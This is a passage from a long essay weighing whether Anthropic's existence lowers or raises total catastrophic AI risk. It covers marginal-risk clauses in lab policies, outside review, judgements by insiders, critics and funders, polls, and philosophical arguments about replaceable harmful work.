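Where risks add up like this, many small increases can produce a large total. Suppose four labs each run a system with a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The total risk is 7.8%. The labs take turns releasing stronger models, each of which raises its lab's risk by one percentage point. The first release raises the total by 0.94 points, which the lab might call marginal. After five releases each, every lab's risk is 7% and the total is 25.2%.

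In this example, each release adds less than one percentage point to the total risk. The last adds only 0.80, less than the first, because each release adds less as the other labs become more dangerous. If one system determines the outcome and each lab is equally likely to build it, each release adds only a quarter of a point, but the total still rises from 2% to 7%.

The choice of baseline causes much of this. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next. The AI clauses compare a company with a less careful rival, so they can only lower the standard. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards is closer to the transport rule, but it is the weakest of the company's three competitor commitments because it requires an effort, not a delay.

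### How far the replies answer this

One reply is that the rise in risk would at least be public. Anthropic has to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. In the four-lab example, it would have to report that its own system carried a 7% risk, not just that its latest release added 0.8 points, and explain what it had done to get governments to act. The August report suggests that the company will publish embarrassing facts. It disclosed, among other failures, that about 50,000 people working for an outside contractor had used the company's models for almost a year without the filters against biological misuse.

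However, disclosure doesn't stop any of the steps. It helps only if governments, customers or employees react. Williams and Freund expect that a report calling the risk unacceptable but defending the release would cause less alarm than a pause. Still, they became more positive about the 2026 policy after studying it closely. They largely accept the collective action argument, and they would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it would not honour.

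Outside review can expose weak support for a company's conclusions, as METR's review of the February report did. Anthropic must obtain a full review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but did not for the August report. The policy bars reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, gives them access to almost everything, and lets them publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

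Reviews so far have had weaker terms. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing. METR later studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and Anthropic withheld much of the best evidence from the public version of that study.

Even a fully independent reviewer of one lab can check only the part of a marginal-risk claim that concerns that lab. The claim also depends on competitors' models and safeguards, which the reviewer may never see. An organisation with access to several labs, as METR had in its pilot study of four companies in early 2026, could check both parts. It could also report the total risk across those labs, which no single lab has to do.

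Promises that depend on what rivals do can preserve a high standard but cannot easily create one. Suppose OpenAI and Google also made Anthropic's second commitment. If all three had strong safeguards, none could drop them without breaking its promise, but if all three had weak ones, none would have to improve, because each promise takes effect only after the others have acted.

If rules bound the whole industry, no lab could treat its rivals' low standards as given. Anthropic agrees that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but publishing a framework does not by itself limit total risk. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic must, by its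 own reasoning, push harder for regulation than it had by the spring of 2026. Amodei's later proposals, such as a compulsory waiting period before companies use new models in their research, partly address that criticism.

Legal liability could also discourage labs from using their rivals' risks to justify their own. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold all five liable. A lab that expected such a ruling would gain less by pointing to its rivals, though liability gives little protection against a disaster that leaves no courts to enforce it.

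### What the rules leave out

All these rules apply when a company decides whether to develop or release a model, or to lower a safeguard. They don't test whether the company should exist. The baseline for a marginal risk analysis is a world where the same company doesn't take that step and its rivals are as advanced as they are today.

Under a marginal-risk rule, the months by which Anthropic has already sped up the field therefore never count against it. They may even count in its favour, because the next Claude looks less risky when compared with the model of a rival that caught up by copying Claude.

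## Judgements by insiders, funders and critics

Many people who know Anthropic or its field have said whether they think the company should exist, a question that company policies don't settle. These people rarely give numerical estimates for the terms in the accounting identity, so their reasons are more useful than their conclusions.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he eventually led research on risks from advanced AI. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. His main reason is that frontier companies are unusually well placed to set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of danger and support suitable regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. His case therefore depends mostly on S, the risk removed when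 rivals become safer.

He prefers today's AI landscape to one without Anthropic, but this bears more on whether the company should continue than on whether it was right to found it, because rivals have already had years to copy Anthropic and react to it. He gives no figures and is unsure of the overall answer. He also thinks he might push harder for AI regulation than Anthropic does, so he is not certain that the company provides all of the S his argument needs.

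His decision to join Anthropic is weaker evidence about the company's net effect than his stated view, because he says he could work at a company that does net harm if his own work there did good. He thinks some safety researchers already do good at companies much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. A safety researcher's choice to work at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that they think the company does more good than harm.

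### What would stand in Anthropic's place

Defenders often complain that critics compare Anthropic with a world in which nobody takes its place. One forum writer instead imagines only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier, and doubts that this world would have as much cooperation with the British government's AI Security Institute, as much research on deliberately misaligned models, or the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI safety work may soon receive. The writer is uncertain about Anthropic's net effect, and argues only that evidence that the company sped up AI development cannot settle the question.

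That is a fair point, but it applies to the benefits too. The institute also tests OpenAI's models, so only the extra cooperation that Anthropic brought about counts in its favour.

Another defender argues that if everyone who worried about AI risk refused to work on capabilities, the main effect would be to leave the work to people who worry less, and progress would slow only a little. The defender asks how long a delay would make refusing worthwhile. In the earlier break-even example, with a safety margin of five percentage points, the answer was 2.5 months.

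In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, the head of the AI Governance and Safety Institute rejects the assumption that somebody will build AGI anyway. Samin thinks the labs could not carry on as they do if the public knew what many of the forum's readers know about the danger.

If he is right, the alternative to Anthropic could be a world in which governments stop the race, and the company's political influence matters more than its market position. Samin accuses Anthropic of working to weaken safety laws in California, New York and the European Union. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, adds in *Anthropic delenda est* that the company has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. She considers this a harm that other AI companies do not cause.

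Even a small political effect could outweigh a careful lab's direct benefit. On Greenblatt's estimates, if Anthropic made a strong international agreement three percentage points less likely, it would add about 1.1 points of risk, slightly more than the one point its safety margin removed in the first worked example. If Anthropic's warnings and its support for some laws make an agreement more likely, the same arithmetic gives a reduction in risk. Samin and Carlsmith therefore disagree partly about whether S is positive or negative.

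### How much the founders sped things up

One critic argues that Anthropic's founders shortened timelines twice, first by scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor, and that no later action could compensate for either. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and thinks Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The growth in model sizes before GPT-3 suggests that GPT-3 came only about eight months early, though this estimate leaves out the team's earlier influence.

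The founders did the first of these things before Anthropic existed. It is evidence about their judgement, but the acceleration it caused would have happened with or without Anthropic, so it does not affect the result of the net-risk test.

Some benefit might also make up for even a large acceleration. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.1 percentage points a month, two years of early acceleration would add 2.4 points of risk. On Greenblatt's figures, making a strong agreement about six percentage points more likely would cancel that. The critic rules out a sufficient benefit for other reasons. They see no safety breakthrough at Anthropic that could justify the speed-up, and they doubt that anyone can ever control AGI well enough. Someone who accepted the critic's dates but was more hopeful about alignment could reach the opposite conclusion.

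Some defenders compare proportions instead of months. One puts spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and spending on capabilities at $200 billion. A lab that added $1 billion to each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by half a percent. An opponent replies that money does not buy similar progress in the two fields. Capabilities researchers have had a widely recognised breakthrough every few years, while two decades of alignment research have produced none that the whole field accepts. If each alignment insight depends on an earlier one, extra money may not speed up the research much.

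Another weakness of the defender's comparison is the assumption that the lab spends about as much on safety as on capabilities. A lab that spent $20 on capabilities for every dollar on safety would still shift the overall ratio towards safety, but it would also speed up AI far more for each dollar of safety research.

### Whether a safer builder would help

Samin's longest argument is about trust. He lists occasions on which Anthropic's leaders loosened or abandoned what others took to be commitments, including the early understanding that it would not push the frontier. He argues that if the leaders were just learning from events, their views would have moved in different directions. He thinks they moved consistently towards fewer constraints, and that commercial pressure explains this pattern better.

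The policy change of February 2026 fits this pattern. But a company that is honestly learning from events can also move in one direction for years, for example if rivals keep catching up and governments keep failing to act. Anthropic's later decisions to delay a training run and to wait before using new models in its own research went in the opposite direction. Samin grants that the other frontier companies are even worse, so his evidence supports the view that Anthropic has a small safety margin over them, which might vanish under pressure, rather than no margin.

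A commenter in the 2024 LessWrong poll *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* argues that investor pressure could lead Anthropic to dismiss warning signs. The company might well stop if a model were obviously dangerous, but most warning signs are ambiguous. A lab that stopped for each one would often raise a false alarm and lose investors' support, so it has a reason to conclude that an unclear sign is probably harmless. On this argument, a lab's good intentions help least when its researchers understand their models poorly.

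Other critics think a safety-focused lab, whatever its intentions, is as dangerous as the lab that would take its place. Samin asks whether it matters if Anthropic's AI kills us instead of OpenAI's, and what good it does if Anthropic builds the fatal system slightly sooner. But the two labs are equally dangerous only if a careful lab has no chance of making such a system safe.

Carlsmith, an insider, thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Hubinger, an alignment research lead at Anthropic, said the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He also said he considered today's models low risk.

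Hubinger was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both statements could be true. Coxon's experience of two labs makes him a valuable witness, but his complaint covers both, so it is little help in judging how much they differ on safety.

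Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Someone could agree with her and still think Anthropic lowers catastrophic risk, the only kind the net-risk test covers.

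### The MisAnthropic statement

A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

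*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Samin, Elmore and Tegmark also signed, as did Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.

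The statement contains no estimate of what the world would be like without Anthropic. Its introduction describes Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. A person could sign it while believing that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, or even that Anthropic's existence lowers total risk. "Not a safe AI company" is a claim about absolute risk. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, agrees that the company has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction.

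The signatories also have conflicting reasons. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon. He is unlikely to object that Anthropic has brought powerful AI closer. People with opposing views can also share the complaint about lobbying. The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of trying to weaken safety bills when it announced the statement, while an accelerationist may object to the rules the company supports. The number of signatures therefore cannot measure how many people think Anthropic has raised catastrophic risk.

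The statement is better evidence about trust, because people with very different hopes for AI agree that Anthropic's safety reputation gives it influence it does not deserve. If they are right, investors and officials may give the company more freedom than they would give an ordinary competitor, which would make its S smaller than its defenders think.

### Tallinn's doubt about his own investment

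Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he says the difference may not have appeared yet. He spoke to Soares and Yudkowsky before investing, and he hesitated because he worried that he would seem to approve of the company.

His comparison is narrower than Carlsmith's. He thinks Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, so the company exists in both of the worlds he compares. He also believes the founders wanted to limit the influence of the profit motive at first. His answer bears on whether safety-minded investors made Anthropic better than ordinary investors would have, but it does not show whether the world would be better without the company.

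Tallinn also has a reason to invest that does not depend on how Anthropic behaves. He invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety, so he has more to give if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations are most needed. Those donations could reduce the damage from fast progress, but any acceleration his investment caused would count against that benefit. He says the donors he works with repeatedly face uncertainty about whether such projects help or harm.

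### Interests and selection

Anthropic's staff have a large financial interest in believing that their company does good. The share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so a stake of one ten-thousandth was worth $150 million. Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict, because a donor who has pledged shares to a good cause also wants them to keep their value. Carlsmith acknowledges the risk and says he will arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see the shares fall. He wrote his assessment before starting work there, which limits the company's influence on it, but he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing.

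One employee who joined in 2021 wrote down in advance what would make them quit, and decided that neither pay nor pledged donations would be a reason to stay. Such a list is useful because the employee writes it before the temptation arises. The employee has published only some of the conditions, including a severe or wilful violation of the responsible scaling policy. After the policy's 2026 rewrite, a forum reader asked what would count as a violation if the rewrite did not.

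The financial interest extends beyond the staff. Many AI safety organisations depend on donors who own Anthropic shares, or hope for grants from them. Defenders count this money among the company's benefits, but it also makes the recipients less independent judges of the company. A commenter in the 2024 poll thought Anthropic had badly distorted incentives across much of the field. An investor who turned down the first funding round said he did so partly to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour.

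Critics have interests too. Signatories of the MisAnthropic statement include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, whose business depends on models that anyone can download. Campaign groups may attract more support if the public distrusts every lab. Most of the mathematicians and philosophers who signed have no obvious stake, but they lack special knowledge of how OpenAI or Google would have behaved without Anthropic.

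Even if everyone is honest, selection can make a group look more united than informed people are overall. Suppose 1,000 well-informed people split evenly over whether Anthropic does good, and 20% of the supporters would work there but only 2% of the opponents. The company would then hire 100 supporters and ten opponents, so 91% of these employees would approve of it. A petition has the opposite bias, since it lists the people who signed but not those who read it and refused.

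The lack of public criticism from former Anthropic staff before July 2024 is weak evidence that they approved of the company. According to Samin, some of Anthropic's severance agreements barred people from criticising the company and from revealing that restriction, and Anthropic did not address the problem until that month.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hubinger gains nothing by admitting that Anthropic is not clearly on track, and Samin weakens his own case by conceding that its rivals are worse. These admissions make it more likely that the absolute risk is high and that Anthropic is at least somewhat safer than its rivals. We can't tell from them how many months the company has added, or how much each month adds to the risk.

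### Polls

At least one poll, *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, asked readers whether Anthropic's "counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation" and whether the company had brought superintelligent AI closer. The poll was a forum thread meant to find topics for debate, and anyone could react to each statement, so it could not show what informed people in general believed. It also predates most of the events that now matter. One commenter noted that many readers disagreed with the claim that releasing Claude 3 had increased risk. That result concerns a single release, and some commenters thought the company as a whole had done harm.

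Another LessWrong poll, *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, specified its baseline more carefully. It asked whether at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind was net positive compared with a world in which someone had paid each company's founders $10 billion to leave the industry for 30 years. This baseline rules out Anthropic's founders doing the same work at OpenAI. But someone could have answered yes because of DeepMind alone.

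In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), members of the Effective Altruism Forum considered whether individuals may work for or invest in safer and less safe labs. One respondent considered it permissible to take a safety job at a safer lab but not to invest in AI companies, and noted that the poll asked what is permissible, not what would be best. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* collected answers from 14 researchers and 1,444 votes from forum readers on disputed questions about alignment, but reports no results on Anthropic's net effect.

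No survey of a representative group of experts appears to have asked the question. A useful survey would specify whether the question is about Anthropic's founding or its continued existence. It would also ask separately who would replace Anthropic, how much safer Anthropic is than that replacement, how much it has sped up AI, and whether anyone can solve alignment in time. Respondents should disclose any shares they hold and any funding they receive from shareholders.

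## Moral arguments about doing what others would do anyway

The net-risk test compares outcomes, but better outcomes may not be enough to make an action right. A lab that lowers total risk could still wrong the people it endangers. It could also have a moral defence for work that raises total risk. Philosophers have studied this problem for at least fifty years, mostly through examples of people deciding whether to do harmful work that someone else would otherwise do.

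### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without his scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

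A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would normally tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. George meets the replacement condition, and because there is only one job, accepting it doesn't add a weapons researcher.

Williams objects that this reasoning ignores the special responsibility people have for their own actions, which they do not have for the actions of others. If George accepts, he develops the weapons himself. Williams connects this responsibility with integrity. According to lecture notes from Pomona College (2019), he thinks people have particular projects and commitments, such as caring for their own child, that they don't treat as interchangeable with doing good in general.

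In Williams's other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a foreign visitor, shoots one. The captives and the other villagers beg him to accept. MacAskill (2014) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that Williams thought a utilitarian was probably right that Jim should accept. Williams objected to treating the answer as obvious. A person can have good reason to be troubled by doing something even when it is right.

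The integrity objection applies more strongly to some people in an AI lab than to others. A researcher deeply committed to never building dangerous AI has the same reason to refuse as George, but a founder whose deepest commitment is to reduce the danger may not. MacAskill gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. The objection can therefore give some people a reason not to join a lab without showing that the lab should not exist.

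### A small difference or no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the general defence in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He distinguishes the claim that an action makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none.

Glover tests the claim about small differences by imagining a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No bandit now causes any villager a noticeable loss, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm rather than zero.

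The same reasoning applies to a lab that calls its effect on timelines negligible. Suppose five labs each make dangerous AI arrive two weeks earlier than it would have without them. If a month of acceleration adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, the five together add about 1.15 points, or 0.23 each. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, 0.23 points equals about 18 million expected deaths. Small reductions in risk matter just as much, so the same reasoning also favors a lab that passes the test by a small margin.

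However, if another lab would have done the same work at the same time, the claim that doing it makes no difference may be true. Glover responds mainly by looking for side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work could do something useful instead, while the rival for the job might never have chosen work for its usefulness. Accepting the job makes the work look more respectable to colleagues. Refusing it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover adds that acts of moral independence weaken social pressure on others.

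Labs have similar side effects, which belong under m, D and S in the accounting identity. Glover notes that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter far more than one by an unknown scientist. Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3, so a public refusal to build larger models might have had some influence. Glover also admits that side effects do not always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might be right to accept the job.

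### Several labs that each make little difference

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that people should usually compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't. Suppose four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and four are already going. A fifth person who could save ten other lives instead should do that, even though an equal share of the miners' rescue would be twenty lives. By the same reasoning, a researcher gets little credit for safety work that a lab would have done just as well without them.

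Parfit adds that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither could have saved him by holding fire. It would still be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

Frontier labs can be in the same position. Suppose three labs are racing, and if any one withdrew, the other two would soon take over its customers and chips. Each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change little, but if all three stopped, dangerous AI might be delayed by years. The net-risk test gives each lab a result close to zero because it holds the others' choices fixed, as the circular baselines in company policies do.

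Parfit needs a way to decide who belongs to the harmful set, since otherwise it could include bystanders. His answer is the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. He illustrates this with two similar cases:

- X gives a man deadly poison, and Y kills him before it takes effect. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so both act wrongly.
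- X gives a man deadly poison. Y can save another person's life only in a way that also kills the poisoned man at once, and does so because he is already dying. If X had not poisoned him, Y would not have killed him. The group is therefore X alone, and Y acts rightly.

A safety-motivated lab would like to be in Y's position in the second case, doing something dangerous only because others have already created the danger, and lowering the total harm. Whether it is in that position depends on what it would do if its rivals stopped. If it would stop too, the rivals could prevent the harm by themselves, so the lab is outside the smallest group that could prevent it. If it would carry on, it belongs to that group. Its willingness to stop when others do therefore matters morally as well as strategically.

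This defence weakens if every lab uses it. Suppose each of the three labs would stop if the other two did. Any two could then end the race, because the third would follow. Each pair is therefore a smallest group, and every lab belongs to two of them. Parfit recognises that a case may have no single smallest group, and then considers what the people involved know or have reason to believe. Labs that know they are all waiting for each other can hardly claim to have no part in continuing the race.

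Parfit also thinks that someone can make the best choice available, given what others do, and still fail to do what they ought to do if they could have persuaded the group to choose something better. A lab that passes the net-risk test may therefore still be at fault if it could have brought about an agreement to slow down and didn't try.

### Taking a replaceable job

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the career adviser 80,000 Hours, defends taking some harmful jobs if the worker gives away much of the salary. In his example, Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she refuses, someone else will take the job and probably cause at least as much carbon dioxide to be released. That person would give little to charity, so almost all of Sophie's donations are money that charities would not otherwise receive. In this example, her taking the job makes some people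 better off and nobody worse off.

Taking some jobs changes who is harmed. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different poor people than her replacement would have. MacAskill thinks taking such a job can still be acceptable if the harm is an unintended side effect and she either does less harm than her replacement or produces a much larger benefit. He thinks a slightly larger benefit is not enough. For example, it would be wrong to bomb a target if this killed 100 civilians and saved 101.

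His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

MacAskill excludes jobs such as contract killer or concentration camp guard from his argument. He also warns that people may burn out or adopt their colleagues' values. He asks only which career an altruistic person has most reason to choose, not what anyone is obliged to do.

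The argument is harder to apply to founding a lab. Sophie fills an existing job, while founders may create an additional competitor. Schindler reduced harm by producing badly, but a frontier lab needs excellent models to keep its influence and revenue. A lab that deliberately stayed behind its rivals would be more like Schindler.

A critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre raises a problem similar to Parfit's. The critic quotes a Wall Street veteran who thinks everyone in mortgage securitisation, the business of packaging home loans for investors, would have to donate more than they had ever earned to undo the harm they caused. If so, an industry can do enormous damage even though each worker seems individually replaceable.

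80,000 Hours later withdrew some of its early claims. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, it apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple view and using it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. If half the harm would have happened anyway, the worker still adds the other half. The employer also might not find anyone else at the same salary. Evidence from oil markets similarly shows that replacement is seldom complete. By 2017, Todd and MacAskill were arguing in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that choosing a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

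### Advice on working at frontier labs

80,000 Hours applies this more cautious view in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024). Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs in safety research, security and risk policy are among the best available for reducing catastrophic risk, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. Most other jobs, including sales, communications and building more powerful models, mainly help the company grow and speed up AI. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they strongly trust the company's leadership and structures.

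As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work whose main effects include hastening transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. It rejects the defence that somebody else would take the job, because a job offer suggests that the applicant would do better work than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. It adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves even if it would get done anyway, a view close to Williams's.

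A defence of one employee may not work for the whole company. The advice also quotes an anonymous adviser who compares one extra researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors at a major AI conference in 2021. The adviser argues that one more person adds very little to capabilities and might later contribute much more to safety, but says this argument does not apply to large labs or funders. A job at a lab can therefore be justified even if the lab itself is not, as Carlsmith also believes.

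80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Risk without consent

Most people endangered by a frontier lab never agreed to the risk. In the first worked example for the accounting identity, the lab lowers total risk by 0.2 percentage points. But it also has a 25% chance of building the decisive system, which then has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the lab has a 2.5% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. One could object that nobody may impose such a risk on people without their consent, even to protect them from a larger one. 80,000 Hours notes that under most non-consequentialist theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

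MacAskill's argument about Sophie suggests the reply that the people at risk would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation, because it can only help them. Human extinction fits this argument better than most harms do, because a lab that makes extinction less likely usually lowers the risk for everyone instead of moving it from one group to another.

There are exceptions, because acceleration changes who is alive when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives three months sooner, then at today's death rate roughly 15 million people who would otherwise have died first will face its risks. Some of them might gain from its medical benefits, but a lab can't assume that all of them would accept the risks.

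A more serious problem is that hypothetical consent depends on the choices people are offered. The captives beg Jim to shoot because the captain has left them no better option. Most people might prefer a race with a careful lab to the same race without it, but still prefer that nobody build the technology. A lab that helped to block that third option could not defend itself by citing their preference between the other two.

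Defenders can also reply that staying out exposes people to a higher risk, which they haven't consented to either. The objection therefore depends on a moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Glover is sceptical of this difference and argues that people who refuse to take part in something bad may preserve their own moral purity while leaving others worse off.

Requiring everyone's individual consent would also rule out cars and power stations. A more practical version of the objection is that an accountable public authority, rather than the company, should decide which risks the company may impose. A lab that passed the net-risk test would still need that authority's permission to build.

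### If every founder reasons this way

Any group of researchers can make the replacement argument, as OpenAI's founders did against Google and Anthropic's founders did against OpenAI. If everyone who finds the argument convincing acts on it, there may be more labs than any of them wanted.

This can happen even if each founder reasons correctly from their own assumptions. Suppose one careful newcomer would lower total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but each further newcomer would raise it by 0.4 points by adding competition. If five groups start labs at the same time, each expecting to be the only newcomer, total risk rises by 1.1 points.

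Mistakes make the problem worse because the most optimistic group can go ahead even if every other group correctly decides not to. Suppose a new lab would raise risk, but each of ten groups has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would lower it. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

Glover finds the question "What if everyone did that?" less useful than it seems. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the answer depends on how precisely one describes the action. The result would be terrible if every chemist made weapons, but little would change if chemists took weapons jobs only when someone equally able would otherwise take them. Similarly, a founder can ask what would happen if people started labs only when doing so lowered total risk, in which case each lab would help by definition.

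Describing an act more vaguely can lead to worse results. In Glover's example, a state disarms because everyone ought to, although its enemies won't, and is then destroyed. On this reasoning, Anthropic's founders did not have a duty to stay out of AI development merely because less careful people might copy their argument.

This reply works only if founders can tell whether they meet the precise description, and people who want to start a company are poor judges of that. Founders also influence later founders. Glover uses the term "spiral" for an effect that builds on itself, as when a party's losses persuade more voters to abandon it. Williams thought George's choice was too private to set much of a precedent, but founding a frontier lab is public.

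Glover also considers whether a consequentialist could secretly follow a rule that would do harm if many people adopted it. He thinks this is coherent, but a lab could hardly keep such a rule secret when it has to explain its purpose to investors and recruits. The universalisation objection therefore gives founders a reason to seek outside judgement of their safety claims and to account for the competitors they may inspire, but it doesn't prove that a particular lab was wrong to enter.

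Fairness is a separate concern. Glover cites Lyons's example of several men pushing a car uphill, where the others have to push harder if one stops. Similarly, when a lab keeps racing while its rivals slow down, the rivals lose more by holding back. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) adds that people who care about fairness may object to someone not doing their share even when this leaves the others no worse off.

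### Justification and excuse

A justification shows that an action was right, or at least permissible. An excuse is a reason, such as an honest mistake or severe pressure, to blame someone less for an action that was still wrong. Glover draws a related distinction between judging actions and judging people. He says we can admire someone's honesty or loyalty and still think those qualities led them to the wrong decision.

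The claim that somebody else would have done it can help justify founding the lab if the claim is true and the lab is safer than its replacement. If the claim is false, it may still excuse the founders if they had good reason to believe it in 2021, though the excuse is weaker if they ignored contrary evidence or stood to get rich by believing it. Founders could also be at fault even if their lab passed the test, for instance if they never seriously considered whether it might raise the risk.

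Failing the test counts heavily against a lab but does not settle the moral question, because the test leaves out the benefits of AI. However, if MacAskill is right that causing harm matters more morally than providing an equal benefit, those benefits would have to far outweigh the added risk.

The reasonable beliefs that excused a lab's leaders for founding it do not justify keeping it open once they learn that it raises total risk. Similarly, if a lab drops a safeguard because its rivals have none, competitive pressure may make its managers less blameworthy, but it does not show that their decision was right.
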